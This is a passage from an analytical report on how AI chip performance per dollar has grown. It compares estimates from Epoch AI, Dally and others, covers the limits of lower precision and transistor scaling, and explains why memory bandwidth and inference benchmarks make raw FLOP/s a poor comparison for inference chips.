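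| Epoch AI, current series | 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Bit-adjusted | Estimated price paid, adjusted for inflation | 49% |

Estimates of growth in computation per dollar are higher when they include the move to lower-precision arithmetic. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, fitted two trends to data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's hardware database. At 16-bit precision, the cost of a given level of performance fell 30% a year, so performance per dollar rose 43% a year. When they measured each chip at the lowest precision it supports, cost fell 41% a year and performance per dollar rose 69%. The second trend can last only as long as precision keeps falling.

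Growth estimates also depend on how researchers group a chip's circuits. Epoch AI has put growth in 16-bit speed at 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. Epoch AI separates general-purpose circuits from tensor cores, which Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply matrices. Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever is faster, so their figure includes the jump in speed from tensor cores.

The bit-adjusted measure fully removes the benefit of using fewer bits only when halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the GPU in the GB300, at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Multiplying each figure by its number of bits gives 36,000 and 56,000, so the 4-bit figure is still higher after the adjustment. Epoch AI credits the GB300 with roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which fits the 4-bit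 figure and not the 8-bit one. Using the GB300's 8-bit performance instead lowers the growth of the whole series from 49% to about 40% a year. The lower rate is safer for a forecaster who doubts that developers will train large models with 4-bit numbers.

Epoch AI also reports that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, released nine years earlier. Most of that gain came between 2016 and 2020, when performance per dollar rose tenfold as tensor cores arrived. The GB300 offers only 3.7 times the performance per dollar of the 2020 A100 at its early-2023 price, or about 30% a year between the two releases. The average over all nine years is another 49% a year, which seems to support the recent trend, but it includes the faster gains before 2020.

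The growth rate also seems to depend on the starting chip in the data of Zheng and colleagues. They put the V100 of 2017 at $92 per trillion 16-bit operations per second and the B200 of 2024 at $16, so performance per dollar grew 28% a year. Their own trend is steeper, at 43% a year, probably because it starts with the P100, which had no tensor cores. Most of the difference between Rahman's 30% and Epoch AI's 49% could likewise come from the choice of years and units, so it is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

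A series based on launches counts a new chip from its release date, but buyers take time to switch. Nearly two years after its release in October 2022, the H100, together with the H200, still took 71% of spending. If the delay is constant, it shifts the whole curve later without making it steeper. In a series as short as three years, though, the delay can affect whether a jump in computation per dollar appears in the data.

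Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar grows 49% a year after adjusting for inflation, or 45% in current dollars. A forecaster who projects spending in current dollars but uses the 49% rate will overstate compute by about 30% after ten years. An estimate based on server prices will also show slower growth than one based on chip prices if the other parts of the server improve more slowly than the GPUs.

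The list-price estimates are also less independent than they look. Zheng and colleagues take their data from Epoch AI's database, and Del Sozzo and colleagues take some of their release prices from it. Epoch AI fills in those prices partly from news coverage and price archives, so an error in the assumed price of one flagship chip could appear in several studies.

### Which measure suits which forecast

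The sales-weighted series is the natural choice for estimating how much compute the whole industry will buy with a projected budget, because it measures what an average dollar bought, including dollars spent on old, restricted or overpriced chips. Its level at the end of 2025 is more useful than its growth rate, which depends heavily on the switch to Blackwell chips.

The average is less suitable for estimating the largest training run of the next year or two. A leading developer may build its cluster from a single new generation of chips, so the forecaster should start from that generation's price, speed and delivery date. Spreading a 1.91-fold improvement evenly over two years overestimates compute before the new chips arrive and underestimates it just afterwards.

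Forecasts that reach decades ahead need a data series that covers several chip generations. The best such series for AI chips is from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who found an improvement of 41% a year, but it includes the arrival of tensor cores, which can't happen again. The rate since the A100, roughly 30% a year, is a more cautious starting point. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves doubt that the rates they measured will continue.

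The forecaster also has to measure chip speed in the same unit as the compute requirement. Epoch AI's training compute figures are not adjusted for precision, so projecting them requires the speed at the precision developers will use. Bit-adjusted growth will be too low for this purpose whenever developers move to fewer bits. If the requirement assumes 16-bit training throughout, the right measure is 16-bit performance per dollar. All these series track purchases, so a developer that rents its chips can face a different trend.

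## Where the gains per dollar come from and which can be repeated

A forecaster who projects a fixed rate of improvement assumes that chip designers will keep finding gains as large as past ones. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has split the company's past gains by cause, and by his figures more than four-fifths came from changes that designers can make only once or have nearly finished making.

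### Dally's thousandfold gain

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the H100 with the K20X, an Nvidia GPU from 2012. The K20X performed 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 performs 4,000 trillion, a gain of about a thousandfold in ten years. Dally attributes the gain to four causes.

| Cause | Gain | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision, from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers | 16× | 40% |
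| Instructions that do more work at once, mainly for matrix multiplication | 12.5× | 37% |
| Smaller transistors, from the 28 nm to the 5 nm manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2× | 10% |

The factors multiply to 1,000, or about ten doublings. Precision and sparsity account for half of those doublings, and adding matrix instructions brings the share to 87%.

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell GPU that performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. He raised the precision factor to 32 and the transistor factor to 3, and added a factor of 2 for larger chips because the B200 joins two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. The product of all the factors is 4,800, close to the 5,000-fold gain on his chart.

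These gains are per chip, and chips have become more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that prices of the fastest GPUs rose 23% a year. At that rate, prices rise about eightfold in ten years, so a thousandfold gain in speed is only about a 130-fold gain per dollar. The factor for larger chips mostly disappears when measured per dollar, since the buyer pays for both dies.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for transistors also looks too small. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of chip manufacturing, reports that the area of a transistor shrank 5.3-fold and its power use fell threefold between the 16 nm and 5 nm processes alone. Dally's factor covers a longer span, so it probably counts only the energy savings. If so, he counts the gains from the extra transistors under the circuits that designers built with them, and those circuits depend on transistor scaling more than his list suggests.

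### Matrix circuits and sparsity

A chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction and fetching the numbers that instruction uses. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an older manufacturing process, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition.

Designers reduced this overhead by giving each instruction more to do. In one clock cycle, the first tensor cores multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Later versions handle larger matrices. With Nvidia's 8-bit matrix instruction, the overhead is down to 16% of the useful work.

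Reducing overhead further can bring little more gain. Total energy use has fallen from 21 times the energy spent on useful arithmetic to 1.16 times, an 18-fold improvement, so removing all the remaining overhead would gain only another factor of 1.16. In Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally describes GPUs as being "as efficient as dedicated accelerators", which implies that a more specialised chip would have little overhead left to remove.

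Sparsity doubles the speed if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Designers could double it again by requiring three zeros in four, but fewer models would work with that many zeros. The gain may not belong in a forecast of training compute, because Nvidia counts sparsity in the headline inference speed but not in the training speeds in its specifications for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

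### From 32 bits to 4

Halving the bits per number halves the data that a chip has to store and move, and it shrinks the multiplier by more than half. A simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so an 8-bit multiplier needs 64 combinations and a 4-bit one needs 16. The energy and area figures below are Dally's, for an older process, and the speeds are Nvidia's, for Rubin without sparsity.

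| Number format | Energy per multiplication | Area of the multiplier | Rubin speed, trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 3.7 pJ | 7,700 µm² | 130 |
| 16-bit floating point | 1.1 pJ | 1,640 µm² | 4,000 |
| 8-bit (integer for energy and area) | 0.2 pJ | 282 µm² | 17,500 |
| 4-bit floating point | – | – | 35,000 |

Rubin's jump from 32 to 16 bits is so large because its 32-bit figure comes from general-purpose circuits, while the lower precisions use tensor cores.

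The latest cut in numerical precision, from 8 to 4 bits, has brought a smaller gain than earlier ones. Dally credits it with only 2×, compared with 16× for the move from 32 to 8 bits, or 4× for each halving. Data movement also limits the benefit of lower precision. By his figures, reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times the energy of multiplying it, and the energy for reading falls only in proportion to the number of bits.

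Developers have already trained large models with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used them for most of the multiplications in training V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit numbers, and its test scores were close to those of an 8-bit version. Both teams kept the more sensitive parts of the calculation at higher precision.

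Rubin runs 4-bit training twice as fast as 8-bit training, so its designers clearly expect 4-bit training to spread. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train a 10-trillion-parameter model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need, but a projection doesn't show that 4-bit training works at that scale.

Only two halvings remain after 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. Even at 4 bits, rounding to the nearest whole number can produce an error of 33%. Dally reduces this to 13% with a floating-point format and 9% with a logarithmic one. Giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor also helps, but the scale factors take up space. An 8-bit scale factor shared by 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, which matters far more for 2-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones.

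If both halvings of precision worked and each doubled the speed, the combined gain would be 4×. Dally credits lower precision with a 32× gain so far. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such gains can continue. They also find that "Huang's law", a popular estimate of GPU progress that mixes precisions, gives nearly twice the rate they measure.

### One pair of chips, several rates of progress

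Comparing the V100 with the A100 shows how much the choice of precision matters. An A100 cost 1.19 times as much per hour as a V100 at the Google Cloud prices Lohn and Musser used. Dally's slides for the ACM, a computing society, list the A100's speed at each precision. *Defying Moore* reports measured speeds on MLPerf, a standard set of machine-learning tasks. The annual rates assume three years between the two chips.

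| What the forecaster counts | A100 speed relative to V100 | Gain per dollar | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations, general-purpose circuits | 1.2–1.4× | 1.0–1.2× | 0–6% |
| 16-bit operations, tensor cores | 2.5× | 2.1× | 28% |
| 16-bit on the V100, 8-bit on the A100 | 5.0× | 4.2× | 61% |
| The same, with sparsity on the A100 | 10× | 8.4× | 103% |
| Measured speed on six MLPerf tasks | 1.2–2.2× | 1.0–1.9× | 0–23% |

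The price of compute therefore either hardly changed or halved every year between these two generations, depending on the row. Dally's chart uses the fourth row. The bit-adjusted measure gives the same result as the second row, because the A100's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves.

The 28% figure best fits a forecast of 16-bit training compute, though the measured gains were lower. The A100's gains ranged from 1.2×, on a recommendation system that spends most of its time waiting for data, to 2.2×, on speech recognition.

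### The limits of specialisation

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argue that specialised chips depend on better transistors far more than their designs suggest. They used the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how performance should rise with the number, speed and power use of a chip's transistors. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the predicted gain to estimate the contribution of better design, which they call the chip specialisation return.

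Chips designed only for mining Bitcoin improved 510-fold in performance per unit of area. Better transistors contributed a factor of 307 and better design a factor of only 1.7. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times faster, but the best of them used their transistors no better than the oldest one. GPUs for computer games drew frames up to 16 times faster, and better design contributed a factor of at most 1.6.

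The first move to a specialised chip brought a much larger gain. The best Bitcoin chips were about 600,000 times better than an ordinary CPU, but only 600 times better than the first specialised chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that a new type of chip brings a one-off boost, after which progress depends mostly on transistors.

Chip design may have more room to improve for AI than for Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners compute one fixed function, which SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, describes as a "confined" task with few ways left to improve the hardware. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that AI has no such single function. In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data, better design improved image recognition up to sixfold on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. They expected these gains to level off as the field matured.

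They also projected how much further each kind of chip could improve before transistors stopped shrinking. They expected 1.4–2.5× for GPUs running games and 2.1–3.4× for FPGAs running image recognition. They wrongly assumed that the 5 nm process would be the last. Nvidia now builds Rubin on a 3 nm process. The projections don't cover GPUs with tensor cores, so the speed of recent AI chips doesn't refute them.

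Recent chips support the wider argument, at least for 16-bit operations. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors and 4.0 times the 16-bit speed, so Nvidia got no more 16-bit speed out of each transistor in four years.

The gains beyond that came from lower precision. Rubin's 8-bit floating-point speed is 8.8 times the H100's, and its 4-bit training speed is nearly 18 times the H100's 8-bit speed. Nvidia achieved some of this by reducing performance in other formats. Rubin performs 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, according to Wccftech, down from 624 trillion for the A100 in 2020. A forecaster who follows whichever format Nvidia currently favours will miss these losses.

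### The physical limits

Even a perfect design would run into limits on energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most operations that a chip could perform per joule with CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of today's chips. They added up two costs:

energy per operation = energy to switch the transistors + energy to charge the wires between them

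They assumed that an ideal chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation and charge the same number of wires. They drew values for these and the other inputs at random from plausible ranges and repeated the calculation many times. Their central estimate was 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Because they expect energy to rise with the square of the number of bits, this equals 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction.

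Rubin is still far from that limit. Nvidia specifies 1.6×10^20 operations a second at 16-bit precision for a 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin GPUs, or 1.6×10^12 per joule. A server with eight H100s achieves about 7×10^11 per joule. Efficiency has more than doubled in four years, even though the Rubin figure covers a whole data centre and the H100 figure only a server. Reaching the central estimate would require a further 180-fold gain, which would take about 20 years if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the rate that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs.

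The energy limit also sets a minimum price for compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that a $30,000 H100 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so free hardware would make compute only 11 times cheaper. If hardware were free and also reached the maximum energy efficiency, a dollar would buy about 10^22 16-bit operations at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 2,000 times what it bought with the H100. Cheaper electricity would raise that figure, as would circuits that recycle energy instead of losing it as heat.

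Limits on shrinking transistors could stop progress sooner. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models the speed of 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 using only their transistor size and number of cores. It assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nm, and that each core needs at least roughly as many transistors as in the past designs that used the fewest per core. The median dates for reaching these two limits are 2030 and 2033. GPU speed would plateau sometime between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit FLOP/s.

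Rubin reached 1.3×10^14 32-bit operations per second in 2026, so Nvidia has entered the predicted range just before the predicted dates. This is not yet evidence of a plateau, because Rubin's 32-bit speed is 6.7 times the A100's, a rise of 37% a year since 2020. The model also leaves out tensor cores and stacked chips, so AI performance could keep rising after 32-bit speed levels off.

The model's conversion to price needs correcting. Epoch AI gives a limit of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming that each chip lasts three years. But a chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for three years performs about 10^22 operations in total, so the figure seems to leave out the price of the chip. Dividing the range by a chip price of $30,000 gives about 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP per dollar. Training runs already fall in that range, although they use fewer bits per operation than the 32-bit operations counted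 here.

### What a transistor costs

Smaller transistors used to be cheaper as well as faster. Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are 300 mm across. A new process lowers the cost per transistor only if it increases the number of transistors per wafer by a larger factor than it increases the wafer's price. *Defying Moore* estimates both increases relative to the 12 nm process.

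| Process | Wafer price | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The cost per transistor fell 38% from 12 nm to 7 nm, but only 4% from 5 nm to 3 nm. The table isn't fully consistent, since multiplying wafer price by area gives 0.37 for 3 nm instead of 0.50.

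Whether the cost fell again at 2 nm depends on which wafer prices are right. Design & Reuse, a chip-industry site, puts a 3 nm wafer from the chipmaker TSMC at about $20,000 and expects 2 nm to cost over 50% more. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites supply-chain sources who put 3 nm at $25,000–27,000 and 2 nm at about $30,000, a rise of 10–20%.

*TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each*, from Live in the Future, which is not an authoritative source, gives a 15–23% gain in transistor density. The cost per transistor would then rise by 22–30% on the higher estimate of the price increase, while TrendForce's figures imply anything from a 10% fall to a 4% rise. The change may be less favourable for A16, TSMC's successor to 2 nm, which has a rumoured price of $45,000 per wafer according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*.

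For now, these increases hardly affect the price of a GPU. An H100 die measures 814 mm², so a wafer has room for several dozen. Even if a wafer cost $27,000 and yielded only 50 working dies, each would cost $540, less than 2% of the H100's $30,000 price. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit margin make up much more of the price. A lower margin could make compute much cheaper, but that would be a one-time gain.

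The slowdown in density matters more, because it limits what designers can fit on each die. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a chip from 12 nm to 3 nm would make a large language model run at most 2.9 times faster, even though the chip's arithmetic would be 14.5 times faster. In that example, moving data to and from memory takes about 26% of the running time, and smaller transistors don't speed it up, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would make the model less than four times faster.

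### Can new designs replace the old gains?

Nvidia has found a new source of gains in almost every generation. On Dally's chart, the V100 was 5.9 times as fast as its predecessor because of tensor cores. The A100 added sparsity, the H100 added 8-bit floating-point numbers, and the B200 added 4-bit numbers and a second die. A forecaster in 2016 who counted only smaller transistors and lower precision would have missed the 12.5× gain that Dally credits to more complex instructions. A forecaster who counts only the sources known today could also miss new ones.

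Some evidence also suggests that chip designs can still improve. *Defying Moore* describes Galileo, a chip design that outperforms the A100 and H100 in simulation on a 12 nm process, though nobody has built it. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a basic 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, it uses about ten times as many per operation as the basic multiplier would.

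Dally's own estimate is similar. He expects about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, compared with the 1,250-fold gain he reports for the previous 12 years. If the full tenfold gain reached buyers as lower prices, it would sustain growth of 41% a year, the long-run rate given by Del Sozzo and colleagues, for less than seven years.

Slower progress could make chips cheaper. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains how, in Cotra's forecast, compute per dollar could improve 144-fold in about 20 years. Better transistors contribute 3×, better chip design 6×, and three economic effects 2× each. For example, manufacturers could spread their research costs over more years if each design stayed current for longer. The total improvement equals 28% a year, with the economic effects supplying about two-fifths of the doublings. These effects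 are one-off gains and depend on enough competition to push prices down.

The record of new designs is a good reason not to forecast a sudden stop, but it doesn't support a fixed rate for decades. Nvidia's latest gains have relied heavily on lower precision, which can't fall much further, and the cost per transistor has nearly stopped falling. Growth of around 30% a year is plausible into the early 2030s, because the tenfold gain Dally expects would sustain it for almost nine years. Forecasts that keep the rate fixed after that rely on sources of gain that nobody has yet identified, so they should at least include a case in which the rate falls.

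## Why operations per second no longer compare specialised chips

Growth in FLOP per dollar is a good guide to AI progress only if a FLOP is worth about the same on every chip. That is still roughly true for training but no longer for running finished models, because a chip generating text spends most of its time fetching data. For AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), Epoch AI estimates that FLOP/s understates the advantage of Nvidia's GB300 over the H100 about tenfold.

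### The bandwidth rule

A chip keeps a model's weights, another name for its parameters, in memory and has to fetch them before it can multiply anything. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move per second. The chip can calculate no faster than its peak and no faster than its data arrives:

speed = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a job requires for each byte the chip moves, so it depends on both the job and the chip.

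Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives specifications for a rack of 72 GB200s. Per chip, these work out to 8 trillion bytes a second of memory bandwidth and 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or about 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. To reach its 8-bit peak, the chip must perform about 625 operations on each byte it reads from memory.

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) together. Suppose it multiplies 8,192 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers, by a grid of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, and every number takes up one byte. The chip performs 1.1 trillion operations and moves about 200 million bytes (the tokens, weights and results), or about 5,500 operations per byte. At that ratio, its memory could supply data for 44,000 trillion operations a second, almost nine times as many as the chip can perform, so peak FLOP/s limits the speed.

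A model has to finish each token of an answer before it starts the next. When serving a single user, the chip fetches the whole grid of weights for each token and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. At one byte per weight, that is 2 operations per byte, so the GB200 runs at 16 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same bandwidth would generate tokens no faster.

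Serving many users at once brings the chip closer to its peak speed, because it can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. With 100 users, the GB200 performs about 200 operations per byte fetched and reaches a third of its peak. But the chip also has to fetch each user's KV cache, which stores earlier results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. The chip can't share these fetches between users unless their conversations overlap.

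Epoch AI applied the rule to a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. By its formulas, reading 8,000-token prompts from 100 users takes 100 milliseconds of calculation and about 1 millisecond of data movement. Writing 1,000 tokens for each user takes at most 50 milliseconds of calculation and about 920 milliseconds of data movement. A server can overlap the two jobs by doing the calculations for new prompts while it waits for the data it needs to write answers. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak compute and 30% of their peak bandwidth.

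Prompt length matters even more. Epoch AI estimated that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to 8,000-token prompts. For 128,000-token prompts, its estimate was only 500 million, 40 times fewer, even though the chips and their FLOP/s were the same.

### Memory size and links between chips

Coding agents send long prompts that mostly repeat earlier ones, so a server with enough memory can keep the KV cache and avoid reprocessing most of each prompt. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested this for the research firm SemiAnalysis by replaying the pattern of real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

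The B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs that differ mainly in memory, and the B300 has 50% more. In a comparison of eight-chip servers loaded with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B300 server could hold a cache of about 43 million tokens, against 22 million for the B200 server. The cache nearly doubled because the model takes up the same space on both. Its 1.6 trillion parameters take about 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits, which leaves roughly 0.7 terabytes free on the B200 server and 1.5 on the B300 server.

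With 384 sessions running, the B300 server read 91% of the earlier text from its fast memory. The B200 server, with only 196 sessions, read 73% from fast memory and nearly 20% from slower memory. Even so, Quilici and colleagues found the two servers similar after accounting for the B300's higher cost.

Slower storage can also make up for a lack of fast memory. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider. The companies added shared flash storage to a B300 server and got 3.7 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour. Without it, 60% of the server's prompt processing was of text it had already processed. WEKA has an interest in that result, but both runs used the same GPUs, so a difference in FLOP/s cannot explain it.

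Links between chips matter because most large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks. If a developer spreads the experts across 72 chips, each chip holds fewer of them and applies them to more users' tokens, so it processes more tokens each time it reads an expert's weights from memory. The chips have to pass tokens to each other at every layer, which is practical only with very fast links. Nvidia sells the same Blackwell Ultra silicon in linked groups of 72 (the GB300 rack) and eight (the B300 server). Epoch AI estimates that a chip in the larger group can do about 1.9 times as much agent work as one in the smaller group.

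The racks' advantage depends on the model and its software. On MiniMax M3, which is much smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip servers produced more output per dollar than the racks. Part of the reason was that nobody had yet tuned the software for spreading M3 across a rack.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is meant to combine FLOP/s, memory and communication between chips into one number (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index models how much of a fixed workload each chip can do and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. The workload represents AI agents, which have long contexts.

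Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit FLOP/s. A forecaster who compared the two chips by 8-bit FLOP/s would therefore understate the gain in inference capacity tenfold.

No single specification of the GB300 is 25 times better than the H100's, but its advantages compound. It has 2.4 times the bandwidth (8 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35) and 3.6 times the memory (288 gigabytes, compared with 80). At 4 bits, Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 of the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s, which leaves 17.5 gigabytes per chip for users' caches. One copy spread across a GB300 rack leaves about 280 gigabytes per chip, or 16 times as much. The GB300 can therefore serve far more users each time it fetches the weights.

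The index measures work per chip, but forecasts usually depend on work per dollar. Epoch AI's price estimates imply that a GB300 cost about 1.5 times as much as an H100 in 2025. At those prices, the GB300 does about 16 times as much agent work per dollar as the H100, but only 1.6 times as many 8-bit FLOP.

### What benchmarks show

Tests on real hardware support the index's direction, but the size of the gain varies widely. FPT AI Factory's *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPUs win the long context inference* compared the B300 with the H200, an H100 with more memory. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported how many agents each chip could serve at once in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark. Nvidia has published its own results on the AgentX sessions.

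| Chips compared | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 and H100 | 8-bit FLOP/s per chip | 2.5× |
| GB300 and H100 | Agent work per chip, modelled by Li | 25× |
| B300 and H200 | Short 8-bit requests per chip, FPT AI Factory | 2.5–3.1× |
| B300 and H100 | Coding sessions per dollar on Qwen3.5, Quilici and colleagues | 12× |
| GB300 and H200 | Agents served per chip (57.5 and 1.4), Mujtaba | 41× |
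| GB300 and H200 | Coding sessions per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia | up to 15× |
| GB300 and H200 | Coding sessions per megawatt on Kimi K3, Nvidia | up to 80× |

In the FPT AI Factory test, the newer chip's gain was close to the ratio of the two chips' FLOP/s. The test used short requests, 8-bit numbers on both chips and groups of eight, which removed most of the newer chip's other advantages. The 12-fold gain, by contrast, partly reflects lower precision, since the B300 ran at 4 bits.

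Another problem is that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to fit on a single B200 server. Quilici and colleagues note that developers had put little effort into tuning its software for the H100's generation. Some of the 80-fold gain comes from that lack of tuning.

The speed each user expects also matters. MLCommons, the industry body that runs MLPerf, tested a rack of Rubin GPUs in November 2026. With five requests at a time, the rack produced 804 tokens a second in total, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, 61 times as many, but each user received only 32 and typically waited much longer for the first token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Blackwell with the H100's generation across a range of speeds. According to a summary on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, Blackwell produced between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens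 per dollar, depending on the speed.

Benchmark results also reflect software improvements. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia got 2.7 times as much output from the same hardware six months after its first attempt. A forecaster who multiplies a hardware gain taken from a recent benchmark by a separate software gain could count some of the progress twice.

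### Capacity to run agents grew faster than compute

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6×, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. The average FLOP therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

The estimate counts every AI chip sold to date and assumes the same work throughout. It therefore describes what the chips could do if they all ran agents, and leaves out any gain from smaller or more efficient models. It also depends on the index's model of a chip that serves long contexts. FPT AI Factory found a much smaller gain for short requests, so capacity for those probably grew more slowly.

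Li attributes the faster growth largely to newer chips and expects it to slow. A rough calculation shows why it should. GB200s and GB300s made up about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a FLOP on these chips was worth ten on any other, replacing all the other chips with these would make the average FLOP only 2.2 times as useful as it was then. After that, capacity would grow no faster than compute until a better generation of chips arrived.

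Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch estimated that total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1× a year and compute 3.4×. Inference can grow almost as fast as bandwidth while bandwidth is the bottleneck, but compute is growing more slowly and will eventually become the limit.

Rubin could bring another large gain. Nvidia reports up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only at the high speed of 160 tokens a second for each user. The gain is likely to be much smaller at lower speeds.

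### Chips designed for inference

A GPU is a compromise because it has to train models, process prompts and generate answers. Several companies now sell or plan chips that do only part of this work, and FLOP/s is an even poorer guide to the performance of those chips.

Groq's LPU keeps weights in SRAM, a fast memory built into the processor. It can read them at 150 terabytes a second, about 19 times the GB200's bandwidth, which suits it to writing answers quickly. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip holds only half a gigabyte, and a developer would need 1,000 chips to hold Kimi K2.6. Nvidia nevertheless paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology.

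Cerebras goes further and makes one chip from an entire silicon wafer, so data can cross dozens of dies without leaving the silicon. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, and a dozen of them could hold Kimi K2.6. That is far fewer chips, but each uses a whole wafer and needs a custom TSMC process to connect the dies, which limits how many chips Cerebras can make.

Another approach is to use different chips for reading prompts and for writing answers. Nvidia announced Rubin CPX in 2025 for reading prompts, where calculation is the bottleneck, and gave it cheaper, slower memory than its standard GPUs. Nvidia's other GPUs, which have faster memory, would write the answers. This setup is less flexible, because an operator who buys the two kinds in the wrong proportion leaves some chips idle.

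Operators already divide the work this way between identical GPUs, with mixed results. Quilici and colleagues found that splitting it between two groups of AMD chips brought only slight gains at high volume and made fast responses slower. According to Nexithon Technologies, TaiChi's developers reported that their system, which combines split and unsplit serving, completed up to 40% more requests on time than either method alone.

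Google now designs separate chips for training and inference. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary*, the network for its inference chip, the TPU 8i, roughly halves the number of steps data takes between chips compared with a torus, a common layout for linking them.

Taalas, a start-up, builds a particular model directly into each chip's circuits. Such a chip avoids most of the work of fetching weights and instructions, but it can't switch to a different model, which is a serious risk when models change so quickly. In May 2026 Epoch AI rated Kimi K2.6 as the most capable open model, and by August its developer had released Kimi K3, with nearly three times as many parameters.

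Independent measurements of these designs are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google, and OpenAI's Jalapeño, but none from Groq or Cerebras. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes Cerebras and Tenstorrent, another maker of AI chips. According to the paper, the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest, so even complete results wouldn't produce a single ranking.

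### One trend line or several

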